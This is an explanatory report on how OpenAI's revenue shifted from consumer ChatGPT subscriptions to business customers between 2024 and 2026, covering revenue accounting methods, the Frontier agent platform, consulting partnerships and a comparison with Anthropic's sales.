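# OpenAI's shift from consumer subscriptions to business customers as its main source of revenue

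## How OpenAI earns money and how its revenue is counted

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and for years most of its income came from people who paid a monthly fee for a fuller version of the chatbot. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference in Napa, California, that most of its revenue now comes from business customers, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). The remark drew notice because OpenAI hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027 and had spent the first half of 2026 behind its rival Anthropic in the business market, as 吕 noted in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026), a brief for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

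OpenAI is still a private company and does not publish its full results. The meaning of "the bulk" depends on which customers OpenAI calls businesses and which of several revenue measures it applies to them.

### What OpenAI sells, and to whom

*OpenAI*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists OpenAI's products and prices and sorts the products into Sacra's own consumer and business categories. OpenAI has not disclosed how it sorts them.

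| Product | Who pays | How they pay (2026) | Sacra's sorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Go, Plus and Pro | Individuals | $8 a month for Go in the US, $20 for Plus, $100 to $500 for Pro | Consumer |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Advertisers | Mostly by the click or by the result | Consumer |
| ChatGPT Business | Workplaces | $20–25 per user a month, or $100–125 for a premium seat, plus credits for extra use | Business |
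| ChatGPT Enterprise | Large organisations | A negotiated price, plus credits for extra use | Business |
| Codex | Developers and their employers | By use, or within a workplace plan | Business |
| API | Developers and companies | By the amount of text the model reads and writes | Business |
| Licensing | Partners, chiefly Microsoft | By contract | Business |

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026. Sacra puts the number of consumer subscribers at more than 50 million in February of that year, and paying business users at more than 9 million. OpenAI added advertising in 2026, which brings in revenue from the free users. Companies buy the advertisements, but the income depends on how many individuals use ChatGPT, which is presumably why Sacra counts it as consumer revenue.

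Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and Codex reads the existing code, edits the files and runs tests. It can work on the developer's machine or on OpenAI's computers, where it can handle several tasks at once. ChatGPT Work does something similar for office tasks. The user gives it instructions, files and access to other services, and it produces work such as a spreadsheet or presentation.

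OpenAI's API (application programming interface) lets a company's own software send text to one of OpenAI's models and receive text in return, so the company's customers may never know that OpenAI is involved. Notion and Salesforce, which make office software, run features this way. OpenAI charges by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, and charges more for tokens the model generates than for tokens sent to it. In October 2026 the standard price for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of its more capable models, was $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million generated.

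Some organisations buy OpenAI's models from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, instead of from OpenAI. Microsoft has the right to resell the models until 2032 and also builds them into its own products under licence. OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to $38 billion in total. These payments are separate from anything Microsoft earns as a reseller.

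OpenAI has publicly described its revenue mix at least twice, without specifying exactly which revenue counts as business and which as consumer. In June 2025 a spokesperson said that the company's annualised revenue figure included consumer products, ChatGPT's business products and the API, according to a news report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. In January 2026 the finance chief, Sarah Friar, similarly listed consumer and team subscriptions, a free tier with advertising, and an API billed by use, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. Revenue from ChatGPT Business and Enterprise is clearly business revenue. API revenue very probably is too, but neither statement makes clear whether all of it counts.

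Revenue from small customers is hard to classify. A freelance designer who uses a $20 Plus plan for client work is spending business money, but the payment looks to OpenAI like any other personal subscription. A student who puts $5 into an API account for a hobby project looks like a commercial developer. If a small firm's five employees each claim a Plus plan on expenses, OpenAI receives $100 a month in consumer revenue. If the firm moves them to ordinary ChatGPT Business seats at $20 to $25 each, OpenAI earns about the same, but the whole sum becomes business revenue. When consumer and business revenue are nearly equal, these differences could determine which is larger.

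### Fixed fees and payment by use

A subscription brings in the same amount however much the customer uses it. An employer with 200 standard seats at $25 a month each pays $5,000 a month whether its staff use ChatGPT every hour or never. The bill changes only when the employer adds or drops seats, moves to another tier, or gets a new price.

When customers pay by use, their bills rise and fall with the amount of work they run. If a retailer runs its customer service on the API and enquiries double before Christmas, its bill roughly doubles in the same month without any new sale by OpenAI. Agents further weaken the link between spending and headcount, since one engineer can run several Codex tasks in parallel, each consuming tokens while the engineer does something else. Workplace plans now combine payment by seat with payment by use. The fee for each seat includes a certain amount of use,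 and the customer buys credits for anything beyond it. Sacra points out that this lets a customer's spending on Codex and ChatGPT Work grow without a matching growth in seats.

Spending of this kind can drop just as quickly, because a customer can cap its use or send work to a smaller model without canceling a contract. Sacra gives the example of a job in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million. The job costs $30 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.50 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna, so a customer that switches to Luna reduces OpenAI's revenue from the job by 95%. OpenAI's price cuts also reduce revenue, at least until customers respond by using more. At GPT-4's launch price in March 2023, the same job would have cost $360.

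When the price per token falls, revenue rises only if use grows enough to make up for it. If the price drops by a quarter, customers must buy a third more tokens to keep revenue level. In the summer of 2026, use appears to have grown easily enough to offset falling prices. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by more than 20% in July, while a Silicon Data index showed the prices of leading American models down by almost a quarter since the middle of that month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the periods overlap only in part and the index also covers other companies' models.

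### Booked and annualised revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned in a stated period, such as a quarter or a year. Annualised revenue, or run rate, scales recent sales up to twelve months, so a company can report a run rate of $50 billion without ever having sold that much in a year. The press also calls it annual recurring revenue (ARR), a term that suits subscriptions better than API use, because API revenue recurs only if customers keep using the API.

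When a company is growing fast, its annualised revenue is much higher than its revenue for the year. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts that Orland reported in *Leaked financial documents reveal OpenAI's revenues surge to $13B but losses mount*. Its annualised revenue at the end of that year was about $20 billion. Both figures can be right, because the lower one includes the much smaller sales of January 2025.

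OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Brockman said, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). Four such quarters would make $40 billion, but OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The September figure is higher because sales grew a lot between July and September.

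The other reported figures are roughly consistent with the quarterly revenue Brockman gave. If annualised revenue passed $40 billion in July after rising by more than 20% that month, it began the quarter at around $33 billion. A steady rise from there to $50 billion averages about $42 billion a year, or a little over $10 billion for three months. If sales had then stayed at the September pace, the next quarter would have brought in $12.5 billion, and the quarterly and annualised measures would have agreed.

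The figures also cover different sales. The spokesperson said in 2025 that OpenAI's annualised revenue leaves out licensing income from Microsoft and large one-time deals, and Sacra still describes it that way. Audited accounts have to include both. If OpenAI counts that income as business revenue, businesses will make up a somewhat larger share of its booked revenue than of its annualised revenue. Anyone who says that more than half of revenue comes from businesses therefore needs to specify which measure they are using.

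OpenAI's method for calculating its annualised revenue is only partly known. Drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, Landymore (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions in a given period to a projection, based on recent use, of how much customers will use its products over a year. OpenAI declined to comment when *Fortune* asked how the calculation works, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

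The length of the recent period is not specified. Forlini notes that companies may extend a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year. The choice affects the result when sales are rising or falling. For example, a hypothetical company might sell $300 million of API use in a 30-day month, an average of $10 million a day, with daily sales rising to $12 million by the last day. Multiplying the month's sales by 12 gives $3.6 billion, while multiplying the last day's sales by 365 gives almost $4.4 billion.

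Anthropic's method is better known than OpenAI's. Willison (2026) quotes a description of it from a column by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cites a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. For example, $100 million of use in 28 days and $50 million of monthly subscriptions would give $1.9 billion. Because 28 days is exactly four weeks, an extra weekend cannot distort the usage figure. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's method has the same two parts.

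The subscription part of OpenAI's annualised revenue is fairly reliable, because most subscribers will still be subscribed next month. The usage-based part assumes that customers will keep consuming at their latest rate, which they haven't committed to do. The more of OpenAI's growth comes from Codex and the API, the more its annualised revenue depends on that assumption.

Investors still treat the measure as the clearest signal of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Last year's total would be of little help in judging a company whose sales rose by half in one quarter. But analysts told Reuters that the measure is sometimes misleading. After an IPO, OpenAI will have to report booked revenue every quarter, as listed companies must.

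### Gross and net counting

Revenue from sales through a partner may be counted gross, which includes the partner's share, or net, which excludes it. Suppose a bank buys $100 of AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20 and passes on $80 to the company that made the model. Under gross counting, the model company records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense. Under net counting, it records $80 of revenue and no such expense. The company receives $80 and earns the same profit under both methods, but its revenue and any ratio based on revenue differ. If running the model costs another $60, the $20 profit is 20% of revenue under gross counting and 25% under net counting.

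The gap between the two methods grows with the provider's cut. If the provider had kept $70, the same purchase would count as $100 under one method and $30 under the other.

Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, while Anthropic records the full amount. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor Mills consulted, attributes the difference to how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. In October 2026, the choice of method accounted for most of a $20 billion correction to press reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

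A Reuters story carried by KSL described OpenAI's practice differently, saying that OpenAI does not include revenue from sales through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. Sacra agrees with Mills that OpenAI records its share, but names Microsoft as the partner. Perhaps the treatment varies by partner.

Gross counting would also raise the business share of revenue, since the customers who buy AI models through a cloud provider are mostly organisations and developers. For example, a company might have $50 of consumer revenue and $50 of business revenue under net counting, where $10 of the business revenue is what it keeps from $30 of sales through partners. Gross counting of the same sales would raise the business share from 50% to 58%, or $70 out of $120.

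## 2023 to June 2026: business sales grow to 40% of revenue

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview and began charging for it in February 2023 with the $20-a-month Plus plan. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Consumers supplied most of that money, but the share from businesses rose from about 20% in 2024 to about 40% in early 2026.

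### Why subscriptions came first

According to Friar, OpenAI changed what it sold in response to how people used ChatGPT. People wanted a more capable and reliable version, so the company sold them subscriptions. When they started using it at work, OpenAI added workplace subscriptions and later usage-based pricing. It also sold access to its models through the API. OpenAI had opened the API in 2020, before it released ChatGPT, but ChatGPT brought in a mass market.

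Individuals were also easier to sell to. One person can sign up for Plus in a few minutes with a credit card, while an employer with thousands of staff usually has to check how a supplier stores its data, negotiate a contract and decide who gets access. OpenAI also hardly needed to look for individual customers, because by October 2024 ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users and 5% to 6% of free users were moving to a paid plan. ChatGPT Enterprise had then been on sale for only 14 months, and ChatGPT Team, now called Business, for nine.

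Consumer use then helped OpenAI sell to employers. OpenAI says in *1 million business customers* (2025) that trials are shorter and introductions at work smoother because so many employees already know ChatGPT. It offers no data on this, but the claim is plausible.

API sales grew because customers built products on OpenAI's models. The job site Indeed uses the API in a feature that invites people to apply for openings, and the retailer Lowe's built an assistant for its shop staff.

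OpenAI has published several counts of its business customers, some of people and some of organisations. In September 2024 its workplace plans had 1 million paid users, including people at universities. The number of paying business users reached 2 million in February 2025 and 3 million by June, according to Magzter's *OPENAI REACHES 10 BILLION IN ANNUAL RECURRING REVENUE*. By 5 November 2025 OpenAI had more than 7 million workplace seats, 40% more than two months earlier.

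On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had 1 million business customers, this time counting organisations. The figure includes every organisation that actively pays OpenAI for business use, through either a workplace plan or the API, so a two-person start-up with an API account counts the same as Morgan Stanley. It presumably excludes companies that buy OpenAI's models only through a cloud provider, because OpenAI specified customers who use its products directly. Most of the million must be small, because they had about 7 million seats among them, and so no more than about one in ten can have had 70 seats or more.

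Workplace use of ChatGPT grew more from new seats than from heavier use by each person. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that ChatGPT Enterprise customers were sending about eight times as many messages a week as in November 2024, while the average worker was sending only 30% more. OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Enterprise by the seat, so new seats directly increase its revenue.

### How the split changed

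Friar told Bloomberg TV on 28 October 2024 that roughly 75% of OpenAI's business came from consumer subscriptions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says 75% of Its Revenue Comes From Paying Consumers* (2024). Speaking at the Money20/20 conference in Las Vegas, she called the company's enterprise businesses "young". The 75% figure has often been repeated since.

Documents that OpenAI had shown investors a month earlier suggest a slightly lower share. The company expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion in 2024, up from $700 million in 2023, and other businesses using its technology to bring in another $1 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Willison. ChatGPT would then account for 73% of revenue, and consumer subscriptions for less, because ChatGPT's sales include the workplace plans. Friar may have been rounding, or describing a more recent month. In April 2026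 she remembered the business share as about 20% when she joined OpenAI in 2024, according to PBS, which would put the consumer share nearer 80%. Consumers probably supplied between 70% and 80% of revenue in 2024.

A year later the consumer share was still about 70%. Global Trade Magazine's *OpenAI Hits $13B Revenue, Fueled by Consumer Subscriptions* (2025) cites the *Financial Times* for that figure, as well as for annual revenue of about $13 billion and 800 million regular users, 5% of them paying. These figures are fairly consistent, since 40 million people paying $20 a month would bring in $9.6 billion a year, or 74% of the total.

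The business share then jumped. In January 2026 Friar told CNBC at the World Economic Forum that it was already 40% and could reach 50% by the end of the year, according to EMARKETER's *Davos turns into the enterprise AI sales showcase*. In August she told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, and she gave the same figure for the start of the year: "We entered the year at 60-40," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

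| Date | Business share | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, when Friar joined | About 20% | Friar's recollection in April 2026, in PBS |
| October 2024 | About 25%, if everything except consumer subscriptions is business revenue | Friar, in BNN Bloomberg |
| October 2025 | About 30%, on the same assumption | *Financial Times*, in Global Trade Magazine |
| January 2026 | About 40% | Friar, in EMARKETER |

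A rise from 30% to 40% in about three months is very steep. If the $13 billion reported in October was OpenAI's annual pace at the time, businesses were paying $3.9 billion a year. At the end of December, they would have been paying $8 billion, or 40% of $20 billion. Business revenue would have about doubled, while consumer revenue would have grown by about a third, from $9.1 billion to $12 billion.

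Some of that growth was probably real, since workplace seats were increasing quickly and use of Codex grew tenfold between August and early November 2025. But the two shares come from different sources, which may have classified customers differently. If the *Financial Times* figure counted some small API accounts or team plans as consumer revenue and Friar's did not, part of the increase would come from the difference in definitions.

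OpenAI's total revenue was also growing fast. Annualised revenue was $10 billion in June 2025 and $12 billion by the end of July, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue*. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026) puts it at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. It passed $25 billion in February 2026, a 17% increase in two months.

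GMT8 Press also reports that OpenAI calculated its annualized revenue by multiplying revenue from the past four weeks by 12, a simpler method than the one the *Wall Street Journal* later reported. That covers only 48 weeks, so the result is low. Multiplying by 13, as Anthropic does for its usage-based sales, would have raised the figure from $25 billion to about $27 billion.

### The forecast of parity

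OpenAI later repeated Friar's January forecast in firmer terms. On 31 March 2026, when it announced that it had raised $122 billion, OpenAI (2026) said that business customers brought in more than 40% of its revenue and were on track to match consumers by the end of the year. Denise Dresser, then the company's chief revenue officer, gave the same share and forecast in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, a note published on OpenAI's site on 8 April (Dresser, 2026). She had just finished her first 90 days at the company.

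Parity was a demanding target because consumer revenue was growing too. Starting from a 60/40 split, business revenue would have to rise by 50% to match consumer revenue if consumer revenue stayed flat, and by 80% if it grew by 20%. The business share had also barely moved since January, from about 40% to "more than 40%", so most of the remaining ten percentage points had to come in the last nine months of the year.

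Dresser supported the forecast mainly with usage figures. Codex had 3 million weekly users, up from the more than 2 million OpenAI had reported eight days earlier. The API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. New customers included Goldman Sachs and State Farm, and existing ones such as DoorDash were buying more.

These figures show strong demand, but revenue is hard to estimate from them because OpenAI does not publish its average price per token, which depends on the models customers choose and on how much text they send and receive. At 15 billion tokens a minute, a difference of ten cents in the average price per million tokens changes annual revenue by about $790 million. Dresser also did not say how many of Codex's users were paying.

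The forecast also marked a change in OpenAI's priorities. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was promoting a plan to sell advertising in ChatGPT and a partnership with Disney around Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since shut down. PBS called the emphasis on business customers a sharp turnaround.

### Frontier and the consulting firms

OpenAI thought the main obstacle for its largest customers was putting agents to work, since its models could already do more than most companies used them for. A company might have one agent that could read its sales records and another that could read its support tickets, but neither could see the other's data. Each new agent needed its own connections to the company's systems and its own rules about what it could do there. Dresser told reporters that most companies still lacked a simple way to use agents as teammates, according to Axios'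 *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for building, running and supervising a company's agents, on 5 February 2026 to solve this problem (OpenAI, 2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent handles a customer's problem by looking up the customer's record, checking the company's policy and filing the change. It passes the case to a person only when it has to.

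Frontier is meant to supply what such an agent needs at each step:

- To find the right record and policy, the agent needs information that usually sits in separate systems. Frontier connects a company's databases, customer records, support tickets and internal software, so that all its agents can draw on the same information.
- To make the change, the agent needs somewhere to work. Frontier lets it open files, run code and use other programs, on the customer's own machines, in a cloud service or on OpenAI's computers.
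- Managers need to know whether the agent is getting cases right. Frontier includes tools for evaluating its work and improving it.
- The company also needs to limit what the agent can do. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, much like an employee's login, so a company could let it correct a bill but keep it out of the payroll.

Customers can keep their existing software and run agents from other suppliers on Frontier, so it would be valuable to OpenAI even when a customer also buys from its rivals. Dresser described Frontier as the layer "governing all of a company's agents". A customer that used it this way would find it hard to remove OpenAI.

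HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers. In OpenAI's most detailed example, engineers at an unnamed company spent nearly half their time working out why hardware tests had failed. OpenAI says agents that read the logs, documents and code cut the search for a cause from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. OpenAI chose to publicise this success, so it gives little idea of how a typical project turns out.

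Friar gave the 40% figure in January, before Frontier launched, so Frontier cannot have brought the business share to that level. At first only a limited set of customers could buy it, and OpenAI's launch announcement gave no price. OpenAI intended it to win the next group of business customers, large organisations that had tried agents but not yet deployed them company-wide.

Many of those organisations also needed help putting the software to use. On 23 February OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with four consulting firms, which it calls Frontier Alliances. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) advise a customer's leaders on where to start, how to reorganise work around agents, and how to get staff to use them. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy, and then connect Frontier to the customer's data and systems.

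For example, an insurer that wants AI agents to handle simple claims has to decide which claims count as simple, what its current claims staff will do instead, and who answers for a wrong decision. McKinsey or BCG would take on these questions. The insurer also has to connect the agents to a claims database that may be decades old, which is the kind of work Accenture and Capgemini do. The consultants were to work with OpenAI's own engineers, who work alongside customers' teams.

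According to TechInformed, Dresser told CNBC that OpenAI turned to the consultancies because they already had deep relationships with the companies it wanted to reach. Each firm agreed to set up a dedicated team whose members would be certified on OpenAI's technology. Accenture was also a large customer and had begun giving ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff.

The partnerships left the consultants free to work with OpenAI's rivals, and all four had already made deals with them, as Quinn pointed out in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*. A consultant could help a client decide to use agents and then recommend Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) saw friction with the companies that sell business software. If customers manage their work through Frontier, they may have less need for those companies' products, and the consultants would be helping them make the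 switch.

### A weak second quarter

Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credits Codex with helping to raise it. By the end of April, Friar was answering questions about missed internal targets. She told Bloomberg that OpenAI was beating its plan "at the highest level" and faced "a vertical wall of demand", but she would not say it had met every target (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products*, 2026). The company declined to give revenue figures.

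The figures for the second quarter came out in August, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported what OpenAI had told investors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) summarises them:

| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booked revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | Up 17–18% |
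| Operating loss | $9.3 billion | $12.3 billion | Up 32% |

This was rapid growth by most companies' standards. OpenAI had taken in $12.4 billion in six months, almost as much as in all of 2025. But second-quarter sales ran at an annualised rate of just under $27 billion, not far above February's $25 billion. The loss also grew faster than revenue, from $1.63 for every dollar of sales in the first quarter to $1.84 in the second.

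Some shareholders were disappointed with OpenAI's growth compared with that of its main rival, Anthropic, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Second-Quarter Sales Show Tepid Growth Compared With Anthropic*. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled over the same two quarters, from $4.73 billion to more than $11.5 billion (Fortune, 2026).

Sales to businesses could have grown quickly in the second quarter even though total revenue grew slowly. SiliconANGLE describes ChatGPT's growth as stalled. If businesses supplied 40% of first-quarter revenue, they paid about $2.3 billion. If consumer revenue then stayed flat and businesses supplied the whole $1 billion increase in the second quarter, their payments would have risen by 44% and their share to 49%. OpenAI has not published a split for the second quarter, so these figures are an upper limit on business growth unless consumer revenue fell.

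OpenAI's executives have described the period differently. Friar told employees on 29 July that "Q2 was no slouch," according to a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed and Quartz (2026) quoted. In November, after sales had picked up, Brockman said the first half of the year had been quite hard for the company, according to 吕.

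## 2025 and 2026: Anthropic takes the lead in sales to businesses

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it made its first sales in 2023. It sells subscriptions to its chatbot, Claude, but far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT. When Anthropic filed a draft of its IPO papers, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic still had more revenue than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from selling to companies and software developers.

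### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic made its accounts public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before an IPO. Its figures are therefore more reliable than OpenAI's, most of which come from leaks and executives' remarks. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). An amended filing added the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

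| Booked revenue | Anthropic (gross) | OpenAI (largely net) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |

Anthropic sold more in the first three months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Its revenue was $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months, compared with about $22.4 billion for OpenAI over the same nine months.

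Anthropic probably passed OpenAI in business revenue before it did in total revenue. In the first quarter, businesses paid OpenAI roughly $2.3 billion, slightly less than half of Anthropic's total revenue. Anthropic's business revenue was therefore already higher that quarter unless individuals supplied more than half of its total, though this comparison doesn't adjust for the companies' different counting methods.

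Much of Anthropic's growth came from large accounts. It had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). A customer paying $100,000 a year brings in as much as 417 people on OpenAI's $20-a-month Plus plan, and all 11,900 together must pay at least $1.19 billion a year.

### Coding agents and payment by use

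Anthropic's best-known product for businesses is Claude Code, a coding agent like OpenAI's Codex. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called it the biggest driver of the company's revenue growth. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was then about $19 billion, so Claude Code directly accounted for only about an eighth of it.

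Coding as a whole was probably a much larger part of the business, because developers can also use Claude through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, could assign to a department in October 2026. That figure covers all AI suppliers, so it suggests how much coding matters to AI companies generally, but Ramp does not publish one for Anthropic alone.

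Anthropic, like OpenAI, charges for both subscriptions and usage, so existing customers pay more as their engineers hand more work to agents. This helps explain how Anthropic's revenue could more than double in three months.

The same arrangement makes the revenue easy to lose. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to pay for computing power it ordered years ahead. Tully counted $630 billion of such contracts in the original filing, and 70% of that amount cannot be canceled. Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. Its top five supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, although none supplied more than a tenth.

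### Sales through several cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models. A company that runs its software on Amazon's cloud can buy Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. This is often easier than taking on a new supplier, because the company has already checked Amazon's security and agreed terms with Amazon.

Amazon also has its own reasons to promote Claude. In April 2026 it valued its stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. When a customer uses more Claude, Amazon keeps part of the sale, its stake may rise in value, and Anthropic needs more of Amazon's computers.

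OpenAI's models were harder to buy this way because its contract with Microsoft restricted sales through other clouds. Friar said on 10 November that she had learned from Anthropic's success how much potential such partnerships had, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026).

### How far the two revenues can be compared

Anthropic counts sales through partners gross, while OpenAI largely counts them net, so comparing their revenue directly makes Anthropic look bigger than it is. This is also the main difference in how they calculate annualised revenue, since both scale up recent sales in roughly similar ways, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

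Anthropic was almost certainly ahead in the second quarter even on OpenAI's method. Anthropic records the cloud companies' cuts as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its operating expenses that quarter were $10.6 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing. The other $5 billion covered the cloud companies' cuts and all remaining expenses, including pay for about 5,300 staff. Even if the cloud companies had taken all $5 billion, Anthropic's net revenue would have been about $6.6 billion, roughly level with OpenAI's $6.7 billion. The real figure must have been well above that, because Anthropic's share-based pay alone came to $2.2 billion over the half-year.

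In September, OpenAI recalculated its revenue for investors using Anthropic's method, which raised the annualised figure from $50 billion to about $70 billion, according to Mills. Raising its third-quarter revenue in the same proportion gives $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's $17 billion. By this estimate, the difference in counting methods explains more than half of the $7 billion gap between the companies that quarter. The estimate is rough because it assumes that partner sales made up the same share of OpenAI's revenue throughout the quarter as in September.

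The choice of method does not affect profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, when OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.1 billion, according to ifeng's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported a $12.3 billion loss for OpenAI in the same quarter, which probably includes costs, such as share-based pay, that the lower figure leaves out. Most headlines about Anthropic's huge losses refer to its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. That loss includes $72.4 billion of non-cash accounting charges, which arose because investments that could convert into Anthropic's shares had risen in value.

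### How many businesses pay each company

The Ramp AI Index uses American businesses' spending through Ramp's cards and software to measure the share that pay for AI and the share that pay each AI company. A business that pays several AI companies counts towards the share of each.

| Share of businesses on Ramp that paid | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | About 36% | About 14% |
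| May 2026 | 39% | 41% |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% |

*OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026) gives the May figures, which put Anthropic ahead, and Kharazian gives the October figures. OpenAI's share rose slightly while Anthropic's tripled, so most of Anthropic's gains came from businesses that were new to paying for AI or that kept paying OpenAI as well.

Many businesses now pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for some AI product, while the shares paying OpenAI and Anthropic add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about 70% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp. These businesses can move work from one supplier to the other without signing a new contract. Begeek notes that they switch easily, depending on the models' performance, their price and the rules that apply to the customer's data.

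The index is based on Ramp's customers, who are not a random sample of American companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that it does not cover free tools, AI features inside other software, or how intensively a business uses AI. The index presumably also misses businesses that buy Claude through Amazon or OpenAI's models through Microsoft, because they pay the cloud company.

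The number of customers is also a poor measure of revenue. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The median business on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median among the top 1% spent about $10,200. Anthropic had about 10% more customers on Ramp than OpenAI, so most of its much larger lead in business revenue probably came from customers who spent more.

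Spending was shifting towards OpenAI by the autumn. Ramp's data had shown OpenAI regaining ground in August, according to Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026). In October businesses' spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, although Anthropic gained more customers. A third supplier, SpaceXAI, grew faster than either, and its share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month.

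### Why OpenAI needed more business customers

Anthropic's results undermined the idea that the company with the largest audience would earn the most. Most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and the rest mostly paid a fixed fee. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by $1 billion and Anthropic's by $6.8 billion. Even with models as good as Anthropic's, OpenAI could not have matched that growth through $20-a-month subscriptions, because an extra $5.8 billion a quarter would have required nearly 97 million more Plus subscribers.

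OpenAI also risked losing business it already had. If 70% of its business customers were also paying Anthropic, as they were on Ramp, a better or cheaper Claude model could reduce OpenAI's revenue almost immediately. But OpenAI could also win back work from these customers, since they already had accounts with it. It tried to do so in the third quarter with new models, large price cuts and more products for automating work.

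The coming IPOs added to the pressure. Elliott expected Anthropic's listing to show whether investors saw AI as a business that sells to consumers or to companies. OpenAI planned to sell shares to the same investors, who would soon have Anthropic's audited accounts for comparison.

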